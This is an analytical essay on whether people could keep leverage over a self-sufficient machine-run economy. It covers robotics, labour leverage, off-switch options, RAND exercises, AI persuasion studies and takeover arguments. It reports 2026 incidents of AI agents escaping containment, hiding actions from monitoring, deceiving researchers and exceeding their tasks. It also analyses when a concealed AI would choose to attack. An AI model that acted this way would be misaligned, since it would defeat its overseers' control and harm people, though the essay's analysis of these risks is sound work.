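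Profit could speed up automation or slow it down. Lee visited Starship, which makes small delivery robots, and wrote that the robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though he knew of no major technical obstacle. He suspects that repairs, human support and low profit margins held them back. Cotra expects the incentive to automate to be stronger in chip production, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees that new factories would be profitable, but doubts that replacing the workers would make each factory much faster.

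The case for rapid progress is stronger for tasks that directly limit AI production than for obscure tasks further up the supply chain, because no company will get rich by automating the repair of one unusual pump in a quartz mine. Cotra answers that a general-purpose robot would learn that job along with thousands of others, much as language models learned to write code and answer history questions from the same broad training. If such robots don't arrive, engineers will have to automate each of these jobs separately, and Lee's figure of fifty years will be much more plausible.

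Cotra and Lee both said what would change their minds. Cotra would become less confident if general-purpose robots stopped improving, or if automation didn't take over more of the work that goes into chips and power. She wants someone to track how many people AI systems need. Lee is watching how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids would persuade him that he was wrong, even if their hands were still poor. Rapid progress in specialised robots alone would not, because he expects those to need people around them.

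### Robots at work

Factories already use many robots, but most are specialised. According to the International Federation of Robotics, companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, mainly for tasks such as welding and moving parts. Cotra and Lee agree that companies have begun making humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, and that these are not yet very useful.

One of the better-documented trials of humanoid robots took place at BMW's car factory in South Carolina. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its robots had spent 11 months there, moving sheet-metal parts from racks to where fixed robots could weld them. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. Figure said the forearm failed most often.

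These are the company's own figures, and they cover one repetitive task. Still, the task is very close to carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor, a job Lee expects people to keep. The forearm failures support his other point, that robots' bodies wear out. The trial also provides little evidence of how a humanoid would cope with a flooded basement or a machine it had never seen.

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, RAND researchers Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) describe attempts to train robots on text, images and other data in much the same way as language models. They think many problems remain, but that a generally capable robot could plausibly arrive in the near future. They also recommend that designers favour specialised robots for security reasons. If companies followed this advice, machine-run systems would probably need people for longer.

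It would take years to build enough robots even if somebody perfected one tomorrow. If companies make 10,000 humanoids this year and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which this rate of growth could supply within her ten-year timeframe. Lee talks about 100 million or a billion, and expects that reaching that number from a working prototype would take 10 to 20 years.

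Repairs and durability could greatly change this calculation, which is why Lee cares so much about how long an elbow motor lasts. If each robot works for ten years, a factory that makes 10,000 a year can eventually keep 100,000 running. If each robot lasts only a week and nobody can repair it, the same factory can keep about 190 running.

### Losing leverage while still needed

People could lose most of their leverage long before AI became self-sufficient. In a debate, Cotra guessed that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If the number is 50 million, or about 0.6 per cent of humanity, everyone else could stop work without cutting off anything essential to AI, unless the 50 million depended on their work.

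At present, a machine-run system would need more people than just its chip engineers, because those engineers need farmers, doctors, and teachers for their children. But as machines took over that work, the system could look after the people it still needed and neglect the rest. It could also replace a striking technician with someone else from the world's 8 billion people, if the job didn't take too long to learn. An untrained person with an earpiece and a head-mounted camera might do the job by following an AI's instructions.

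If a machine-run system still needed a few engineers, everyone else would have to rely on those engineers' sympathy. The peace researcher Johan Galtung called this kind of indirect influence "the great chain of nonviolence". During the American civil rights movement, for example, Black protesters in the South won support from people in the North who had more influence over the national government. This could also work with a machine-run system if its last engineers had family and friends outside it. Choosing isolated or well-paid engineers would weaken this influence.

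*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions now serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but even more because the institutions can't work without people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. If it taxed the profits of AI companies instead, that reason would weaken. Governments that get most of their money from oil already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

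Redistributing the profits would help people pay their bills, but it could make this problem worse. Citizens who once supported the government with their taxes would depend on it for their income, so they would have less leverage than when they earned their own. They could live comfortably and still have less and less say in what the economy did, which the paper calls relative disempowerment.

High wages would not prove that people's leverage was safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. While machines do only some tasks, they make people more productive at the others. But as fewer tasks remain, more people compete for them, and even the last task that needs a human may pay very little if billions of people can do it.

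People may also stop learning the skills that would give them leverage, since a strike by people who no longer know how to do the job poses little threat. If students expect machines to take over electrical work in five years, few will spend four years training for it. Vermeer and colleagues warn that after a large attack by hijacked robots, too few people might be trained to repair the damage, because robots had been doing the repairs.

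People would probably resist gradually losing power to machines. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out conflict and collective action. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it. People often react to what they expect a technology to do, so serious opposition might begin well before machines had taken most jobs.

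American dockworkers have already used their leverage to protect some of it from automation. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, and the contract they agreed the following January kept limits on automation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* does consider such resistance, so Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. The paper argues that companies and countries which limit automation may lose out to those that don't, and that companies enriched by AI can use their money to influence politics and public opinion. This is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to expect it to fail, since a port, for example, can keep its human workers for decades if ships have no better port to use.

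The history of democracy offers some evidence about how well people respond to a gradual loss of power. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which governments eroded democratic rights. Nearly 70 per cent ended in full authoritarian rule, though other research finds that most countries that became authoritarian later reversed the change, especially in the past 30 years. Those reversals happened while governments still needed people, and might not be possible against a system that no longer needed them.

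### The last one per cent

Lee thinks people will remain necessary mainly because they can adapt to so many kinds of repair. He expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and people to do the rest. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, crawl under a floor or fix a robot that has stopped. A system that depends on a mine in Chile also depends on someone there to deal with whatever the robots can't.

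If a machine-run system still needed 1 per cent of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers, that would be 36 million people. The number could be lower, because AI systems don't need every part of today's economy. It could also be higher, because the remaining work would be scattered. A mine that needs a person for ten minutes a day still needs one living nearby.

The repairers might have considerable leverage, because one missing repairer could hold up a mine full of expensive machines. But they would also be the obvious people to replace next, since a robot that could do their work would be worth far more than their wages. Human bodies have advantages that engineers can't yet copy, such as skin that heals and the ability to work for decades. Lee thinks a machine with such advantages might require a completely different technology, though he doesn't claim that nobody could ever invent it.

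Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have almost no use for people. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that happy, healthy, free people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. It gives the example of chess, where a person working with an AI plays better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that differed from each other more than people do.

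The examples of chess and diagnosis are about thinking, so they do not show that a machine can get under a floor to mend a pipe. The argument works better as a prediction about a superintelligence that could design any body it wanted than as a description of robots in the next ten years. Until a better robot exists, people could be useful simply because they are already here.

Even if AI were better than people at everything, it could still gain by leaving some work to them, just as a lawyer who types very quickly may still pay someone to do the typing. Economists call this comparative advantage. It suggests that people could find useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that they could live on what they earned. If a robot can do a day's repairs for $5, including power and wear, an employer has no economic reason to pay a person more than $5 for the same work.

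Yudkowsky and Soares's word "free" is also important, because a system that needed people's labor would not necessarily need their consent. Lee imagines a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, but thinks it could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers. Cotra worries that if AI systems came to need only a few thousand people, they might be able to rely on coercion or on volunteers who had changed sides.

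Forced workers can have some leverage. In the summer of 1953, thousands of prisoners in the coal-mining camps at Vorkuta, in the Soviet Arctic, stopped work. The authorities needed the coal and offered shorter hours and more contact with their families. When the prisoners at one mine held out for more, soldiers shot and killed dozens of them. The mines depended on prisoners' labour but not on any particular prisoner, so the authorities could kill some to get the others back to work.

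## What harm people could do to such a system

If a machine-run system no longer needed anyone's work, it could ignore strikes. People might still be able to harm it by damaging its buildings and machines, disconnecting it, shutting it down, or building a rival AI. But they might still depend on it for food, water and electricity, so a seriously damaging attack could harm them even more than the system.

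### A few factories and some very large buildings

The hardware that AI runs on comes from very few places. By most estimates, TSMC makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML supplies. Three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need. Many of the finished chips go into a fairly small number of huge data centres. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest one in operation had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

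Accidents at chip factories give some idea of how long repairs take. After a strong earthquake hit Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC said that more than 70 per cent of its factory equipment was working again within ten hours. In March 2021 a fire damaged a Renesas chip factory in Japan. Output took about three months to return to its earlier level, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. In both cases people did the repairs, and nobody was trying to stop them.

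Deliberate attacks on a concentrated industry have a mixed record. In 1943 the German town of Schweinfurt made nearly half the country's ball bearings, which almost every vehicle and aircraft needed. American bombers attacked the town in August and again in October, when they lost 60 of about 290 aircraft, and then did not return for four months. Germany used the time to move machines elsewhere. It also drew on stocks and redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production. Later attacks on fuel plants and railways did far more damage, partly because the bombers struck them repeatedly.

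In Germany's case, human adaptability helped the side under attack. A machine-run system might adapt in the same way, so its concentration would help attackers only if they could do enough damage before the system spread out.

Spreading a system over many sites can greatly reduce the harm an attack does. If attackers could disable five sites before the system reacted, they would halve the capacity of a system with ten equal sites, but reduce that of a system with a thousand by only 0.5 per cent. However, a thousand sites need more guards and repairs than ten. Dispersal also slows the training of large models, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly and work best close together. Copies of a finished model can run far apart, so a system that had stopped training new models could disperse more easily than AI companies can today.

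The system could also *harden* its sites, for example with spare parts, stronger buildings and their own power supplies. People may do much of this for it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, as part of a plan to avoid strategic disaster while AI advances. This is a sensible precaution against a hostile country, but a data centre that can survive an attack by a foreign army can probably also survive one by the people who used to own it.

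To shrink the system, attackers would also have to destroy its capacity faster than it grew. If capacity grew by 50 per cent a year, they would have to destroy more than a third of it every year, or more than half if it doubled every year. Smaller losses could still make people a constraint, for example if the system diverted resources from expansion to guarding its sites.

### No global off switch

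*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) assesses three emergency measures against a *rogue AI*, meaning one that operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Vermeer imagines that such an AI has spread, or will soon spread, to computers around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to take quickly by itself. He leaves out physical strikes on power supplies and computing centres because they would be difficult to carry out globally.

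The most drastic measure is a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse*, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded in space that can damage electronics on the ground. It would be used to destroy the hardware the AI runs on, or at least enough of it to weaken the AI severely. Vermeer thinks a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of explosions. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and the only realistic test would be to set one off. The construction of large computing facilities may shield them especially well.

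The electricity grid would probably suffer more damage, so people could lose power and communications while many of the AI's computers survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer argues that the measure could make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to threaten people more than it hurt people's ability to respond. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover first, and people would then have done themselves serious harm for no benefit.

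People could shut down the internet worldwide to try to stop the AI from copying itself to more computers and to prevent its copies from coordinating. This would not remove the copies that already existed, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt banks, power and water systems, emergency services and armed forces.

Shutting down the internet also might not work, because it has many alternative routes and few central points, and thousands of organisations in different countries run parts of it. Vermeer thinks that physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. He considers some ways of disrupting it more feasible, but a capable AI might get around them, since some of the systems people would switch off exist mainly for human convenience. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*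 (2026) reports that powerful AI systems in general also run on many computers, with "no single plug to pull", and that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

The third measure is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, but calls it highly speculative. He also suggests combining the measures, with the nuclear pulse as a last resort, but warns that even the combination might fail. His main conclusion is that people should focus on preventing such a crisis, because they have no reliable way to end one.

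This is strong evidence against a global off switch that one country could use at short notice, but weaker evidence that people could do no serious harm, because Vermeer's criteria exclude some of the more promising measures. Many governments could each cut the power to data centres on their own territory, for instance, if they had agreed on a plan beforehand. Vermeer says that earlier coordination would make other responses possible.

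Another difference is that his rogue AI hides on other people's computers, whereas a machine-run economy would own power stations and factories that could not move. These would be easier to find but harder to do without. People can delete the rogue AI from a hospital's computers and keep the hospital. But if a machine system runs the hospital, the water supply and the trucks that bring food, people need another way to run them before they can safely shut it down.

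### Fighting AI with AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI program that people might use against a rogue AI. One, which he calls *digital vermin*, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. The other, a *hunter/killer AI*, would look for and remove copies of the rogue AI. Both would do much less damage to human infrastructure than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown.

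The programs would have to be controllable enough and effective enough at the same time, and Vermeer thinks that may be impossible. To beat an adaptable opponent, a hunter/killer AI might need to act and change its methods without waiting for permission. But the more freedom people gave it, the less sure they could be of stopping it afterwards. Even a built-in off switch could be a weakness, because the rogue AI might find it and use it.

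Vermeer suggests that people might make up for the handicap of human control by giving the hunter/killer AI more computing power, provided that an AI's abilities depend on its computing power. The hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to steal time on scattered machines and get past their defences.

An established machine-run system would probably have the advantage over a rival AI working for people. The system would own most of the data centres, so the rival would have to run on what was left. People would also need time and chips to train it, and the system might control the supply of chips. A rival AI would therefore be most useful if people had built it before they lost control of the computers, and had kept some of their own to run it on. It would also have to stay on their side, and Karnofsky doubts that most AIs would.

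A small group might release a rival AI that it could not control, and that AI might take over computers or factories the system was using. People could therefore remain a security risk even if they were too weak to damage the system themselves. But they would have little reason to expect a better life during the fight or under the winner.

### Robot Insurgency

In 2025 RAND also tested how American officials might respond to an attack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. About 50 people took part in all, including 17 current or former government officials. They played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president.

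At the start, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had acted on their own and spread through computer systems worldwide, and were now taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

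The players found it hard to choose a response before they knew who had attacked. If China was behind the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter or prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If rogue AI agents were behind it, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to secure networks and stop the agents from spreading. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could have prevented the right response a week later.

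Some measures seemed worthwhile whoever the attacker was, including strengthening the defences of essential services, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to deal with dangerous robots and vehicles. But the players thought the government had little ability to shut down such machines. Private companies own most of them, many come from abroad, and the players were unsure which were vulnerable or how to switch off only the vulnerable ones.

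They also said that the United States had no detailed plan for such an attack and had not built the capabilities for one. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI models, backups for essential services and a private channel to China. Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet network, so the government would need another secure way to communicate. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread as far as it had in the scenario.

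The exercise is better evidence about preparedness than about who would win. RAND wrote both halves of the scenario beforehand and chose to focus on a loss of control, so nothing the players did in the first week could have prevented the spread in the second. Nobody tested whether the players' proposals would work. Still, many of the players had experience in government or AI policy, and they had trouble saying what the government could switch off.

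### What the laboratories stopped in 2026

Real incidents the following year gave AI companies several occasions to stop their own systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced this second pause hours after disclosing that other agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

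OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled the release at the end of September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, nearly two months later.

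The September pause was shorter. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Before that, OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off internet access for the models in training.

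This was a little like Vermeer's idea of using AI against AI, but in much easier conditions, because OpenAI's agents were searching the company's own network with its permission and nothing was trying to stop them.

Outsiders could not fully confirm that the repairs had worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI's kill switch also failed in the September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

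The next pause, which did not follow an accident, came on 30 November, when Anthropic said it had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It said it would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before it would use a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to release models quickly.

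These decisions show that people could still interrupt the development of the most capable AI systems, and that companies would sometimes do so to their own disadvantage, but not that people could stop an independent system. Each company stopped work on computers that it controlled and supplied with electricity that it paid for. It did not need a rival's consent, and the model could not continue the training elsewhere. A self-sufficient system would not need anything that its former developer could cut off.

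Stopping a training run delays the next model, which helps if that model would be the dangerous one, but it doesn't stop models already in use. If people had already put an earlier model in charge of factories and power grids, they would have to remove it from each one.

### Agreeing in time

People who could in principle do a great deal of harm to a machine-run system may still act too late to make a difference. They have to notice that something is wrong, work out what is responsible, agree on a response and carry it out before the system has spread, hardened its sites or made itself independent. If the system needs 30 days to do that and people need 40 to respond, they will be too late, even if their plan would have worked on the first day.

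Noticing and identifying an attacker can take longer than the attack itself. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, the same delay as in RAND's exercise. Google disclosed in September, and only after questions from a newspaper, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Both developers had access to their own records, so identifying an independent system that hid its activity would probably take longer.

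Agreement is hardest to reach early on, when a shutdown would be most effective. The evidence is usually weak then, and the system may still be useful to many people. By the time the evidence is overwhelming, shutting the system down may be impossible, or so expensive that some governments prefer to leave it running. People can also disagree about the danger when the facts are fairly clear. In the week that OpenAI announced its second pause, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, has also called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

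Governments could save time by agreeing beforehand what they would do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible ways to contain an AI, and that developers and governments improve international coordination. There has been some progress since the Robot Insurgency players asked for a channel to China. As Condon reports, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to share information on the dangers of AI, though that is still far from a joint plan to switch anything off.

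Small groups could act without waiting for anyone's agreement, but they might make matters worse. In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, the players discussed what ordinary people should do once they knew the agents were loose. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that people might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The players never settled the question. Eight billion people would be much less of a threat to the system if nobody could tell them which machines to leave alone.

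Governments may also have reasons to put off a decision. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The players struggled to decide when the attacks amounted to a national crisis. The state had also publicly supported and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure. In the second half, a competing model appeared that was just as capable and had few safety restrictions. Anyone could download it, and the government lost the leverage it had in the first half.

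## How a capable system could neutralise resistance

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a far more dangerous opponent than the scattered agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. In *We'd Lose*, the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. According to Kraus, they compare such a conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

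Their argument has three main premises. A superintelligence would find ways to win that people don't foresee, it would act only when it expected to win, and it would need few resources to start. The argument needs all three because people could block an attack they foresaw, switch off a system that acted too early, or notice one that had to gather large resources first. Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises, so critics have partly had to fill them in.

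The book illustrates the argument with a fictional AI called Sable. It steals a copy of its own weights, runs the copy where nobody is monitoring it, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a superintelligence only after that, and then invents microscopic factories that build copies of themselves. Sable therefore does much of its damage with methods people already know about.

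Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which merges understanding with acting and makes anything intelligent enough powerful by definition. The objection is good, but it shows only that the definition doesn't prove an intelligent AI would be powerful. An AI might still be good at both understanding and acting.

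### Thinking and testing

Timothy B. Lee disputes the first premise in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow an AI through training rather than design it, so even very clever engineers can't predict in detail how it will behave. Lee thinks that living things, wars and elections are also impossible to predict in detail, however clever the predictor. A more intelligent agent would have better ideas about them but would still need to test those ideas, which is slow. Intelligence would then have diminishing returns, since an agent that spends most of its time waiting for results gains little by thinking faster.

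Drug trials partly support Lee's view. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, even though the companies have already tested them on cells and animals and stand to lose a lot of money if they are wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their book's website, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They accept that waiting would slow an AI down, and compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping would still take an hour, so the whole trip would be only two and a half times as fast, at 72 minutes.

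But they expect a superintelligence to shorten the time spent on physical testing too. It could get more out of old data, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was right. They point out that Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers tested the theory during the eclipse of 1919.

The Human Genome Project is a weaker example. It finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, a modest gain for such a large effort, even though better methods let it map most of the genome in the last two years. Predicting protein shapes would have been a better example. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could often work out in hours what might take a laboratory months. However, DeepMind had trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about fifty years.

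Readers of Understanding AI argued over the same point. One said that nobody can simulate a rocket launch atom by atom, so engineers have to simplify, and they can find out only from a real launch whether they simplified correctly. Another answered that engineers build new kinds of skyscraper without first watching several fall down. Both have a point, because engineers understand steel frames very well, but nobody understands nearly as well how a country would react to an attempted takeover. So the first premise is more convincing for machines than for politics.

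A system might need only existing means to neutralise resistance, such as drones, malicious software and dangerous pathogens. People have no complete defence against any of these.

### Waiting for a sure win

The second premise has a long history. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of things a superintelligence might be able to do, which includes avoiding any takeover attempt that people could detect and stop. If an AI did this, people could infer very little from years of good behaviour about what it would do later.

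To time an attack well, the AI would have to predict how a war or a political crisis would go. Lee doubts that anyone could do this reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares often use chess as a comparison, but chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board, whereas generals usually know little about the other side's plans.

Waiting could also be dangerous for the AI, because its developer might replace it or a rival might act first. Suppose it has a 35 per cent chance of winning today and would have a 90 per cent chance in five years, but each year it runs a 20 per cent risk of being replaced. Its chance of lasting five years is about a third, so waiting would give it roughly a 30 per cent chance of winning. It would do better to attack now. People would then be more likely to face a weak early attempt, which they might defeat and learn from, but it might also come sooner than they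 expected.

An AI that waited would have to hide its intentions in the meantime. AI systems have sometimes concealed what they were doing from the people monitoring them, both in tests and in real use. As far as anyone knows, none has done so for the months or years such a plan might take.

Kraus thinks the book makes concealment too easy, because Sable's developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects that an AI could be behind the plague. He suggests that real companies could use cheap, fast language models to check a powerful AI's memories, messages and outputs for signs of a plot. The training pauses of 2026 support him to some extent, since they show that companies do sometimes react to warnings, though they also show that the warnings kept coming.

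How long people have to prepare depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *The Problem*, an online essay about superintelligence, argues that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. The human brain could not easily grow larger because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. One commenter replied that if AIs of roughly human ability exist for several years first, people will already have capable AIs to help them when the stronger ones arrive.

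Lee also points out that anyone who plays the moves recommended by their own copy of a chess program has an even chance against that program. He therefore thinks the important comparison is between the best AI and "humans advised by the second-best AI", and expects rival companies to catch up within months, as roughly happened on ARC-AGI-3. But people would still have to trust the second-best AI.

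### A trillion dollars and no factory permit

Lee thinks the third premise does not account for how much governments and large companies already own. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained much political power from it, because the bomb and the codebreaking needed resources that only governments had. Roosevelt and Churchill remained in charge, although Fermi and Turing were more intelligent.

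In a discussion on Understanding AI, Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers that wants to build an army of robots. It would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. If the AI built on a deserted island instead, it would first need a port and an airport, and someone would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make rifles, but not the heavy weapons needed for a world war.

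One reader answered that the AI could take over systems people already obey. Workers in an automated warehouse pack whatever the software tells them to, so an AI that controlled the software could send almost anything anywhere. Lee saw how this would cause a lot of disruption, but not how it would lead to control of the world.

Lee's objection is strong against an AI that starts out hiding on someone else's computers, but it hardly applies to a machine-run system, which would already have the factories, the permits and an innocent reason for every delivery. He accepts this, saying in the same discussion that it is "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His solution is to keep AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure, which would mean not building the machine-run system.

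### Cameras and drones

To neutralise resistance by surveillance, a system would need sensors where people live, software that could tell a conspiracy from an ordinary gathering, and some way of acting on what it found. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest and that it reduced later protests. The police were still human, so this is evidence that software makes existing force more effective, not that it can replace it.

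People adapt to being watched. In 2019 protesters in Hong Kong wore masks, shone lasers at cameras and bought train tickets with cash so nobody could trace their journeys. But the authorities did not need to recognise every face to suppress the movement. The pandemic emptied the streets, a national security law followed in 2020, and the police arrested the best-known organisers, most of whom had never tried to hide.

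To use force, a system would need machines that can find and reach people, and the fuel and repairs to keep them running. The war in Ukraine provides the most relevant evidence so far. By most estimates, drones were causing the majority of casualties on both sides by 2025, and vehicles could hardly move within several kilometres of the front. Soldiers hung nets over roads and used jammers, and drone builders got round the jammers by steering drones through a long glass fibre. People piloted most of these drones, and each side had factories and engineers supplying it. Civilians without a similar supply of equipment could not keep adapting for long.

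A system that relied on force alone would need a great many machines if anything like the historical ratios of guards to inhabitants applied, so it would have good reason to look for methods that needed fewer.

### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion would take far fewer resources if it worked. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. Its four experiments compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

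In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated the statement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers counted only the change beyond what they saw in that group.

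In most groups, the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and got about eight paid hours to research them.

| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
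| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

The coaching gave debaters a serious chance to adapt. For about eight hours, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. But their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and they were still about four points behind the AI in the same experiment. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

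The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion very well, whether or not the claims were true. People were bad at noticing which claims were false.

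The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

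### From changing minds to keeping the peace

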